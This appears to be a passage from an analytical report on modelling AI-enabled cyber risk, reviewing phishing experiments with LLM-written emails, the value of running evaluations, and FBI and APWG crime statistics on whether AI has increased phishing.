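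Murray and colleagues reply that numbers, unlike phrases such as "significant uplift", let experts see exactly where they disagree. The argument over ransomware deposits supports this, since it turned up one specific factor to investigate. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures but consider them useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even relying on the figures for that is optimistic for now. In the invented example, B's added loss is less than three times A's, so a tenfold error in one estimate could easily reverse the order.

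### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on another. They run in one direction, from a test score to a loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks that can also be used in reverse, to infer the likely causes of events in the world.

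Say an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has made phishing much more effective (all numbers here are invented). The analyst would expect a sharp rise in successful phishing with a probability of 60% if it has, and 20% if it hasn't. If the rise then happens, the chance that AI has made phishing much more effective goes up to:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

If one estimate changed, every estimate that depends on it would change too. A developer could therefore start with expert guesses and correct them as incidents and test results came in. The final output might be the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, instead of a fixed threshold.

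Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing that includes the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters. Including filters is an improvement on SaferAI's models, which leave out how defenders might respond on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. But the network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is well before any loss. If the supply of money mules limits how much a gang can steal, the network could show a growing risk while thefts stayed the same.

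The proposal is also much less developed than SaferAI's. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative models, and they say that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. They warn that security companies may overstate phishing to increase demand for their products, so a network that relied on industry reports could become more precise without becoming more accurate. They add that even a perfect network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, because that is a decision for society.

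Anterola and colleagues address a different gap by accounting for how the developer releases the model, whereas SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, less for one with restricted access, and possibly more for one that anyone can download. With this factor, a developer could estimate how much loss it would prevent by limiting a model to approved testers, as OpenAI initially did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. But Anterola and colleagues chose the factor's values as illustrations, and they describe the evidence for how well release conditions work as the weakest part of their model for estimating harm.

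### When a test is worth running

A large added loss is a reason to act, but not always a reason to test. Testing is most useful when the result could change a decision, and it will not change one if the developer already knows enough to decide on a safeguard.

If a safeguard against any one of threats A, B and C costs $180 million a year and prevents all the loss that AI adds, a test of B has no value in deciding whether to buy the safeguard against B, even though B has the largest added loss. The developer is confident that AI adds between $300 million and $500 million to the loss from B, and the safeguard is worth buying anywhere in that range.

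The loss from A is less certain. Its $150 million is an average of a 25% chance that AI adds $600 million and a 75% chance that it adds nothing. Without a test, the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard, because it costs more than the average loss it would prevent. A reliable test would reveal whether AI adds the $600 million, in which case the safeguard would save $420 million after its cost. The test is therefore worth 25% of $420 million, or $105 million a year, before subtracting the cost of running it.

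C's average of $200 million comes from a 20% chance that AI adds $1 billion and an 80% chance that it adds nothing. Without a test, the developer would buy the safeguard and gain $20 million on average. With a perfect test, it would buy the safeguard only if AI adds the $1 billion, and its average gain would be 20% of $820 million, or $164 million. A perfect test is therefore worth the difference, $144 million, which is more than the test of A is worth.

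However, a perfect test for a rare catastrophe probably doesn't exist. If the test were right only 60% of the time, it would raise an alarm in 44% of cases, and most of those alarms would be false. The developer would gain about $41 million by following the test and $20 million without it, so the test would be worth only about $21 million.

| Threat | Decision without a test | Value of the test per year |
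|---|---|---|
| A, reliable test | Don't buy the safeguard | $105 million |
| B, reliable test | Buy it | Nothing |
| C, perfect test | Buy it | $144 million |
| C, test that is right 60% of the time | Buy it | About $21 million |

With realistic tests, the developer should start with A, which has the smallest added loss of the three. Different invented numbers would change the order, but it would still depend on how uncertain the developer is, how reliable the test is and what the developer would do with the result. If the developer planned to release the model in the same way whatever the tests found, none of them would help with the release decision.

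Murray and colleagues make a related claim in their methodology paper, that risk models can show where further evaluations would have the greatest impact. Their cyber results don't yet show this, because all four factors they analysed contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total loss. The human experts disagreed most about quantities that no test of an AI model measures directly, such as how many attackers there would be and how much damage each attack would do. If these quantities are the main source of uncertainty, a developer might learn more by paying for better crime data than by building another benchmark.

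### Rare disasters and harms without a price

Estimates of rare events are hard to check. In the example, AI raises the yearly chance of disaster C from 0.1% to 0.3%. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 98% at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one, so two decades without a disaster would do little to show which rate was right. Yet the ranking depends on such estimates. If the chance without AI were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, tripling it would add $400 million a year to the estimated loss, making C equal to B.

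Averages can also miss extreme losses if estimators assume the wrong distribution of outcomes. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates the risk that companies face from software flaws, models losses with a log-normal curve, a common choice, and notes that this curve understates the most extreme losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. They asked experts for averages and ranges, but people find it hard to judge the likelihood and size of extreme losses intuitively. They suggest modelling these losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

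Losses are even harder to estimate for attacks that nobody carries out today. Their baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so an estimator has to guess the number of future attackers without a current number to scale up. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. The worst-harm view is mainly about such attacks, so estimated loss can't replace it for them.

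A dollar estimate also leaves out much of what victims suffer. SaferAI's data-theft scenario draws partly on the breach of Vastaamo, in which a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. A loss estimate can include ransoms and the cost of repairing systems, but not the patients' fear that others would read about their treatment. It also treats a $1,000 loss the same whether the victim is a pensioner or a bank. Murray and colleagues recognise that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm, even deaths, and say they used dollars for simplicity.

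The choice of which costs to count can also distort comparisons. The $500 billion baseline that Anterola and colleagues use leaves out stolen intellectual property because it is hard to measure, which would understate the harm from espionage. The baseline also includes spending on defence, so a company that buys better protection adds to the measured harm of cybercrime even if it suffers fewer attacks.

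An evaluator can avoid some of this by reporting deaths and other serious harms alongside financial losses, without converting one into the other. Some developers' thresholds already do this. For example, xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. Someone would still have to choose between a test that might prevent deaths and one that might prevent a larger financial loss, but they would make that choice openly instead of hiding it in a formula that converts deaths into dollars.

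## What the phishing experiments measured

SaferAI asked simulated experts to estimate how much AI would help an amateur phisher. Other researchers have measured part of this effect by sending people AI-written emails and recording the click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link.

The worry behind these trials predates ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) warned that AI could remove a trade-off that had limited attackers. A phisher could send one crude message to a million people or a well-researched message to a few, but had no time to research a million people. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell used Wikipedia data to generate personal emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, for a fraction of a cent each. He never sent them, so the study didn't test whether they would fool anyone.

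### The first trials on people

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people around a university and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups and sent each group a different email aimed at Starbucks customers. The first was an ordinary phishing email from the internet. GPT-4 wrote the second. People wrote the third by following the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible and relevant. The fourth combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad.

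*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, with 101 participants. This time, an AI tool searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote an individual email. The tool used GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing, both now well out of date. It found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets. In one group, the researchers could correct the AI's work before the email went out.

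| Email | Click-through rate, 2023 | Click-through rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI and people combined | 43–81% | 56% |

The two trials are weak evidence about how fast models improved, although Heiding and colleagues concluded that models had become much better at deception in a year. The AI had more help in the second trial. In 2023, GPT-4 received a short request for a gift-card offer. In 2024, the model had research on each target and a prompt of more than 2,000 characters, which included the V-Triad's principles. The fairest comparison from 2023 is therefore the combined group, and the 2024 result of 54% is well within that group's range of 43% to 81%.

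### What 101 participants can show

With about 25 people in a group, a click-through rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.20

The margin for the difference between two such groups is larger, about 28 points. AI and the experts both scored 54%, but the AI's true rate could be anywhere from 28 points below the experts' to 28 points above it. AI much more clearly outperformed the control emails, by 42 points, with a plausible range of about 20 to 65.

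A technical mistake makes the comparison with experts even less certain. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), disclosed that the link displayed wrongly in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, or 8 of 11. That leaves 5 clicks among the other 13 recipients, or 38%. Without the mistake, the AI might have beaten the experts, but 13 people are too few to tell.

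The gap between the AI emails and the control is real, but it doesn't show how much AI added, because the emails also differed in personalisation and persuasive technique. The AI emails mentioned recipients' projects and interests, while the control was a spam message that the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it. The experts did as well as the AI by sending everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project.

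Microsoft has helped to spread the figure that AI-written phishing is 4.5 times as effective as ordinary phishing. The figure very probably comes from this trial, because 54% divided by 12% is 4.5. By the same calculation, phishing by human experts was also 4.5 times as effective as ordinary phishing. The ratio depends heavily on a few clicks, since the unrounded control rate of 11.5% corresponds to 3 clicks among 26 people. If one more person had clicked, the ratio would have been 3.5, and if one fewer had, it would have been 7.

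All the participants had also signed up for a study, stated their field of work and agreed to receive emails, so they were probably more willing to click than strangers would be. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen the email.

### Where the savings come from

If AI only matched the experts, its advantage has to be in saving time or money. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching and writing to four targets by hand, and it took about 34 minutes per target. With AI doing the work and a person checking it, they needed less than three minutes. A fully automated email cost about four cents in model fees.

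They then estimated the phisher's income:

income per email = payoff × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money

They set the payoff at $136, an industry estimate. Nobody had a credible figure for the last term, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where a typical website converts 2.35% of its visitors into customers. On these numbers, an expert's email brings in an average of $1.73 and an automated one $1.72. But they assumed that an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and the automated system one minute. After subtracting costs and what the phisher could have earned at an average US wage, the expert loses $31 an hour and the automated phisher makes $66 an hour.

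The 30-minute assumption is hard to reconcile with the trial, in which the experts sent one email to the whole group. Spread over 24 recipients, 30 minutes is 1.25 minutes each. The expert would then take in about $83 an hour before wages and other costs, compared with $103 for the AI. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that a shared email is unlikely to work on larger and more varied groups. AI therefore saves the most when a phisher wants to reach thousands of people who have little in common.

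The borrowed conversion rate is a bigger problem because it ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries. At the low end, even the automated phisher would earn more in an ordinary American job. In the 2026 version, an attacker who spent $16,120 building the system and could otherwise earn the world average wage would have to target 2,832 people to break even at the high rate and 45,860 at the low rate. The researchers' headline claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, depends on this rate. The researchers also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so they say their profit estimates are probably too high.

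### A field trial on 7,700 employees

A much larger trial separated the effect of AI authorship from the effect of personalisation. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues worked with a German university that already sent its staff fake phishing emails as training. They presented the results in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

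The researchers started with 7,741 staff email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, a program searched the web for the address, read the first five results, wrote a profile and composed a personal email. It used small models that an attacker could run privately. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 others by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The remaining staff got a generic email written by either a person or GPT-4o.

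| Email | Clicks, staff with public information | Clicks, staff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | Not sent |
| Personal, by a person | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | Not sent |
| Generic, by AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, by a person | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

These rates count only delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personal AI emails, which is the share of all those sent.

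Staff clicked on the generic emails at similar rates whether AI or a person wrote them. Over both kinds of staff, 3.7% clicked on the AI's version and 4.1% on the person's. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable trial on about 9,000 university employees, using emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, AI also matched human writers in that trial. Fluent writing alone seems to give a phisher little advantage.

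Personalisation made staff more likely to click. Among staff with public information online, the click-through rate was 5.9% for generic emails and about 1.8 times that for personalised AI emails. The generic groups were small, so the plausible range is roughly 1.3 to 2.5 times. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%, but most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, and those people clicked less often. The effect is still large enough to matter to an attacker, though it is well below a tripling and even further below 4.5 times.

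The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, though with only 99 delivered emails, the expert's true click rate could be about 16% to 33%. AI was far cheaper, at less than $0.03 per email, or about $0.29 per click. A person spends seven minutes on each email, which costs $0.26 at the world average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, or $1.08 per click. At the US wage, a click costs about $17. AI is therefore the better choice for an attacker who will take any mailbox in a large organisation, but one who needs to get into a particular mailbox would still do better to write the email by hand.

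Better models would probably narrow the gap. The models in the trial had 3 to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading systems. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had warned its staff to expect fake phishing, which probably lowered all the rates.

### When personal details help

Only 6.3% of the staff with the most public information about them clicked, compared with more than 12% of those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when they had more material, because they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. Prominent staff may also be more careful with email, although the results for the generic emails showed no clear sign of that.

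*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that accurate detail does make phishing emails more persuasive. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their responsibilities, a colleague's name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails to each person, using four levels of detail. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when GPT-4o had only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it had all the details.

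The participants knew that the emails were fake, and they reported what they would do, so the percentages can't predict behaviour in a real inbox. Their explanations are more useful. Many found an email convincing because it described work they did. Other emails were unconvincing because they got details wrong, such as one that mentioned lesson plans to somebody who never writes them. Both studies therefore suggest that a spear phisher gains more from correct, relevant facts than from a long profile, which fits the Golden Gate Institute for AI's view that researching targets is a bottleneck.

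More detail also reduced reporting. Among people who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while more would simply delete it. Security staff rely on such reports to warn everyone else, so a personalized email could do damage that its click-through rate doesn't measure.

### Tests on simulated victims

Trials on people are slow and require researchers to deceive participants. Meta avoided both problems in CyberSecEval 3 (2024), a set of security tests, by having one language model try to persuade another that played the victim, while a third judged the conversation. Evaluators can repeat such a test for every new model, and unlike the email trials, it covers a conversation of several messages.

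But the result depends heavily on which model plays the victim. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to rate how suspicious the 51 AI-written emails from their 2024 trial were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of them, and GPT-4o flagged 15%. More than half of the human recipients had clicked. Rating an email is a different task from playing its recipient, but an evaluator who used these models as victims could easily have concluded that the same emails would fool no one or almost everyone, depending on the model. Simulated victims are useful for comparing attacking models, but evaluators would have to check the simulation against human results before using it to estimate how many people an attack would fool.

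### What a click leaves untested

In all the trials on people, the researchers took steps to get their emails past spam filters. Heiding and colleagues sent theirs in batches of ten, and Czybik and colleagues had the university put their server on its filter's approved list. The filters might not have stopped the emails anyway. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's filter, it flagged one.

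A filter built on a language model might do better. In the test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude caught about 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and companies would be unlikely to accept a filter that blocked even a few percent of their ordinary mail.

After a click, a password thief still needs the victim to enter a password on a fake page. If the account requires a second login check, the thief has to get past that too. The thief then has to find something worth stealing, move the money and collect it through someone such as a money mule. In the trials, the link led to a survey or a page of security advice, so none of these later steps could happen.

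The additional people who click on a better email may also be less likely to enter their passwords. Suppose a crude email gets 40 clicks and half of those people enter their passwords, which gives the thief 20 accounts. A better email gets 100 clicks, but the 60 additional people are more careful, and only one in ten of them enters a password. The thief now has 26 accounts, a 30% increase from 150% more clicks. These numbers are invented, and a convincing email might instead make people more trusting on the next page. Researchers could test this with a harmless fake login page that records whether someone starts typing but never stores the password.

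In invoice fraud, a click may not matter. The fraudster needs an employee to believe a message and approve a payment, and the email may contain no link. A better test of that threat would measure whether finance staff follow changed payment instructions or phone the supplier to check.

### Why a scammer might want an implausible email

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, which raises a different doubt about click-through rates. He considered scams in which the criminal has to correspond with each victim for days or weeks before receiving any money. Most people who reply to a plausible email will become suspicious later, after using up the scammer's time.

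In a hypothetical example, a scammer writes to a million people and makes $2,000 from each gullible person who replies and nothing from anyone else.

| Email | Gullible people who reply | Others who reply | Profit if a conversation costs $20 | Profit if a conversation costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 10,000 | −$41,600 | About $159,000 |
| Implausible | 50 | 500 | $89,000 | About $99,900 |

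The implausible email is much better when a person has to handle every conversation. But if AI can hold the conversations for ten cents each, wasted replies hardly matter and the plausible email is better. Herley's argument is therefore a good objection to testing emails alone, but it is weaker once a model can take over the correspondence. It also applies less to password theft, because doubtful visitors to a fake login page cost the attacker almost nothing.

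### Persuasion over a whole conversation

A model that can persuade someone over many messages could do the most labour-intensive part of a scam. It could also help with attacks that the email trials don't represent, such as talking an accountant through a false payment or keeping a money mule cooperative.

The best evidence that models have this ability comes from outside cybersecurity. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation is much closer than a click to the loss that a fraud victim suffers.

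Fraud is harder than canvassing for donations in some ways. A canvasser can make an honest appeal, but a fraudster has to keep up a false identity while the victim can ask a relative or call the bank. The fraudster also has to get a stranger to start talking and then collect the money without the bank's fraud checks stopping the payment. The donation result therefore can't be used to estimate how many scams would succeed.

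The result from Hackenburg and colleagues is still a stronger reason for concern than the email trials, because AI outperformed people who were already very skilled. In the field trial, AI wrote generic emails about as well as a person and personal ones less than half as well, so its advantage was mainly lower cost. If the advantage in skill carries over to fraud, AI would make each conversation more likely to succeed as well as cheaper. To test this, researchers could have a model pose as a supplier over several days, with the employer's consent, and count how often staff approve a payment that the employer has arranged to block.

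## Whether AI has increased phishing

None of the phishing experiments could show whether criminals steal more now that AI can write their emails. Crime statistics come closer to an answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and saw none. They used one count from the FBI and one from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public.

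Victims' phishing complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center barely changed in ChatGPT's first full year, from 300,497 in 2022 to 298,878 in 2023, according to the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*. They had nearly tripled before ChatGPT existed, from 114,702 in 2019 to 323,972 in 2021. Something other than language models caused that increase, so it is hard to attribute any single rise or fall to AI.

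APWG's monthly count of phishing attacks climbed until early 2023, fell sharply, and then stayed fairly level. APWG attributed the fall to Freenom's closure. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows 597,789 attacks in April 2023 and no more than 425,808 in any month since, so the count fell by at least 28% between April and May 2023.

### What the Freenom drop can show

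A phisher who steals passwords usually needs a fake login page with a web address. Browsers and email companies block addresses that people report, so phishers regularly need new ones. Freenom provided them for free. After it closed, APWG found far fewer phishing sites, even though phishers could still write as many emails as before. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing.

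Their conclusion depends on APWG's count of "attacks", by which APWG means phishing sites. APWG notes that phishers may advertise one site through thousands of customised links. Losing free web addresses would reduce the number of sites even if phishers sent just as many emails linking to the sites they had left. The count would also stay the same if AI let a phisher send ten times as many emails linking to one site. The Freenom drop is therefore good evidence that phishers used fewer addresses when addresses cost money, but much weaker evidence about how many people received phishing emails.

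The closure may also have removed mostly sites that did little harm. As an invented example, suppose a typical throwaway site earns $3 before someone blocks it, while a more successful one earns $500. If the price of an address rises from zero to $5, the phisher gives up the throwaway site and keeps the successful one. The number of sites could fall by a third with almost no effect on victims. FBI complaints for 2023 are consistent with this, since they fell much less than APWG's count.

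Freenom closed within months of ChatGPT's release, so its closure could have hidden an increase in phishing due to AI. If the closure alone would have cut the number of phishing sites by 40%, and AI raised it by 20%, the count would still have fallen by 28% (0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72). Nobody can separate the two effects from this count alone.

The more recent case of Tycoon2FA, a service that helps criminals run phishing attacks, supports the importance of infrastructure without depending on APWG's count. After a setback, the service moved to other hosting companies and changed how it registered domains. Microsoft (2026) judged that it had only partly recovered in the first quarter of 2026. Writing new emails would have been easy by then, so something else was slowing its recovery. But the partial recovery also shows that phishers can find substitutes for lost infrastructure. In APWG's second-quarter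 data on business email compromise, criminals bought domains from many companies, and the most popular supplied only 16%.

### Complaints and losses since 2022

The FBI's later reports add two years to the figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda used. The table combines the *2024 IC3 Annual Report* with the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Phishing complaints | Phishing losses | Business email compromise complaints | Business email compromise losses |
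|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 321,136 | $160.0 million | 21,832 | $2.74 billion |
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

The newer figure for phishing complaints in 2022 is higher than the one in the 2023 report, probably because the FBI now combines phishing with spoofing, in which a criminal fakes the sender's identity. On the combined figures, complaints fell by 7% in 2023 instead of staying level. The figure for 2022 losses changed much more. In 2023, the FBI put it at a little over $52 million, according to My Central Oregon's *Americans lost $10.3 billion to internet scams in 2022, the FBI says* (2023), and the newer figure is three times as high.

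Phishing complaints then fell by 35% in 2024 and hardly moved in 2025. This would be even stronger evidence against a surge than Lukošiūtė and Swanda had, except that the mix of countries the complaints came from may have changed greatly in 2025. Complaints of all kinds from the United Kingdom fell from 102,692 in 2024 to 4,106 in 2025. If all of these were about phishing, phishing complaints from everywhere else roughly doubled, from about 91,000 to 187,000. If none were, they stayed level.

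The ages of complainants also suggest a change. Phishing complaints from people who gave an age under 60 rose from about 10,000 to about 104,000 in one year. Some of the increase must come from more complete records, since the share of all complaints with no age fell from 37% to 22%. The rise is still too large to ignore, and the total alone does not show it.

The FBI's category covers text messages and phone calls as well as email, so a wave of scam texts can change the number of complaints without changing losses much. In 2024, the FBI received 59,271 complaints about fake demands for road tolls, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint.

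Reported phishing losses understate what phishing costs, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a thief phishes an employee's password and uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the FBI may record the loss as business email compromise. Business email compromise losses are therefore a better measure of serious harm, and they have been much steadier. They rose by 11% between 2022 and 2025, which is close to what inflation alone would produce. Complaints about business email compromise rose by 16% in 2025, but complaints about all internet crime rose by 17%.

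APWG's count also stayed fairly level. APWG (2026) reported 3.8 million attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. It counted 1,069,681 in the second quarter of 2026, about 5% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. But June 2026 had 34% more attacks than May and the highest monthly total in more than three years.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI for 2025, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* notes that the FBI did not track this category in 2024, so the figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

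The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, without requiring evidence that a criminal used it. A complaint about losing money on a fake AI company could get the label even if a person wrote every message. If a worker clicked on an AI-written email, the complaint would get the label only if the worker suspected AI and said so. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

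Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints to the FBI, or about 0.4%, are labelled as mentioning AI, as are 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses in AI-labelled complaints, about 70% of the total. The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-labelled complaints, but even if all the others were about phishing, only about 5% of phishing complaints would mention AI.

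These percentages are poor estimates of how much phishing AI writes, because a victim usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show how much phishing AI has caused. If AI writes 80 of every 100 phishing emails but the total hasn't changed, it has replaced human writing without adding any emails. If the total instead rises from 100 to 125 and AI writes only the 25 new emails, it has increased phishing by 25% while writing 20% of it.

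The same problem affects a widely quoted figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cautions that most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure would also rise if established gangs began using AI without carrying out more attacks.

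### Why the counts might have stayed level

Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain the level phishing counts by arguing that the work of writing messages never limited the amount of phishing. At least four other explanations could account for the level counts, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Writing was not the limit | Attacks stay level even after most phishers adopt AI, and change when addresses, hosting or ways to collect money change |
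| Phishers adopted AI slowly | Attacks stay level at first and rise later |
| Filters stopped the extra emails | Email companies block many more messages, while complaints stay level |
| Emails got better without becoming more numerous | Attacks stay level, but more recipients fall for them or lose larger amounts |
| Victims report too few attacks | Surveys or bank records show a rise that complaints miss |

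Slow adoption looks like a weaker explanation now than it did when Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. It was reasonable then, and they cited a 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to support the idea of a gradual increase. But criminals have now had more than three years to adopt tools that are cheap and easy to use, and some clearly did. CSIS reports that in leaked chats, members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages.

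The jump in June 2026 could be the start of the delayed rise. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) also shows an increase around that time, with 2.2 million phishing reports for May to July, 43% more than in the previous three months. But those earlier months were unusually quiet, and the new total is only 9% above the one for August to October 2025. The two organisations may also share some sources. If slow adoption is the right explanation, the counts should keep growing over the next year.

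The FBI's loss figures give some support to the idea that phishing emails have improved. Phishing losses tripled in 2025 while complaints stayed level, so the average loss per complaint rose from $362 to $1,127. Better emails could raise the average by fooling people who have more money or who would once have been suspicious. But the average loss from business email compromise, where a convincing message should matter at least as much, fell slightly, from about $129,000 to $123,000.

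A few large thefts could also have raised the phishing figure. One business email compromise reported in 2023 took $50 million from a construction project in New York, though banks froze most of the money. That is more than twice the total losses reported in that year's 298,878 phishing complaints. The average phishing loss fell from $498 in 2022, before most criminals could have used ChatGPT, to $63 in 2023. Because the average varies so much, one year's increase is weak evidence that phishing emails improved.

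Criminals may also be getting better at keeping what they steal. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In the cases it pursued, banks froze 71% of the money in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The mix of cases also changed. There were more account takeovers in 2025, and some involved 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. Even so, losses can rise because criminals move money faster, without any change in phishing emails.

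Filters are the hardest explanation to check with public figures. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in the first quarter of 2026 and described most as generic, low-effort messages. That is some evidence against a large volume of carefully personalised email, but figures for a single quarter can't show whether Microsoft is blocking more than it did before ChatGPT. The German field trial, in which the university's filter missed nearly every email, doesn't settle the question either, because a filter might block email from a real phisher's unknown server regardless of the text.

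Many victims don't report. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group, it found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to the police. But if the reporting rate is low and stays the same, complaints still rise with the number of victims. If 100,000 people fall for phishing and 20% report it, the FBI receives 20,000 complaints. If the number of victims rises by half, the FBI should receive 30,000. For complaints to stay at 20,000, the reporting rate would have to fall to about 13%. This could happen if people got used to phishing and stopped reporting it, but flat complaint counts are not evidence that it did.

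Some email systems treat phishing messages as harmful, so they stop users from forwarding them to APWG. This could help explain why APWG's separate count of email campaigns, which it identifies by subject line, fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose to 83,951. A real change in phishing could also have caused some of this movement.

Phishers have also moved to other channels. APWG (2025) reported that email campaigns were declining while criminals were using text messages and QR codes more. In the second quarter of 2026, one of its members, Crane Authentication, found 40% more phishing by text message and 20% more by phone than in the previous quarter. Counting only emails could therefore make phishing look level while the same gangs reached more people by phone. The FBI's category includes texts and calls, so this shift explains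 a decline in email campaigns better than it explains level FBI complaints.

### Evidence from gangs that collect the money

Recent cases of business email compromise fit the view that getting the money out matters more than writing the messages. The security company Fortra, another APWG member, tracks attempts to obtain bank transfers this way. Attempts rose 136% in the last quarter of 2025, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*, then fell 25%, according to APWG (2026), and then rose 88%. Overall, they more than tripled in nine months (2.36 × 0.75 × 1.88 ≈ 3.3).

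Fortra attributes much of the latest rise to one gang, which it calls Scripted Sparrow. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, along with an invented email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the victim's executives. AI could easily write such an exchange. But Fortra also says the gang controls a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at American banks, so it may have escaped the usual shortage of mules. Fortra's figures can't show whether the accounts, the emails or something else let the gang expand. They also cover only the attempts that one company sees, which may not represent fraud as a whole.

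A case in the FBI's 2025 report shows how thieves can fail to collect the money even after their email has deceived the victim. In March 2025, a house buyer in Missouri followed false instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a thief. The FBI's team had the account frozen. Its owner turned out to be the victim of another scam, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, thieves deceived a city government in Oregon into sending over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the city's bank recalled the money. The thieves needed an account that no bank was watching. Better writing wouldn't have helped them, because they had already persuaded the city to pay.

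The newer figures moderately support the view that writing was not the main limit, mostly because slow adoption becomes a less likely explanation each year that the counts stay level. However, a doubling outside Britain may not be visible in the FBI's phishing total, and APWG's count would not include extra emails that led to the same sites. The figures also can't rule out a smaller effect, in which AI raises the number of victims somewhat but another stage prevents a larger increase.

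### Harm, AI's contribution and the use of a test

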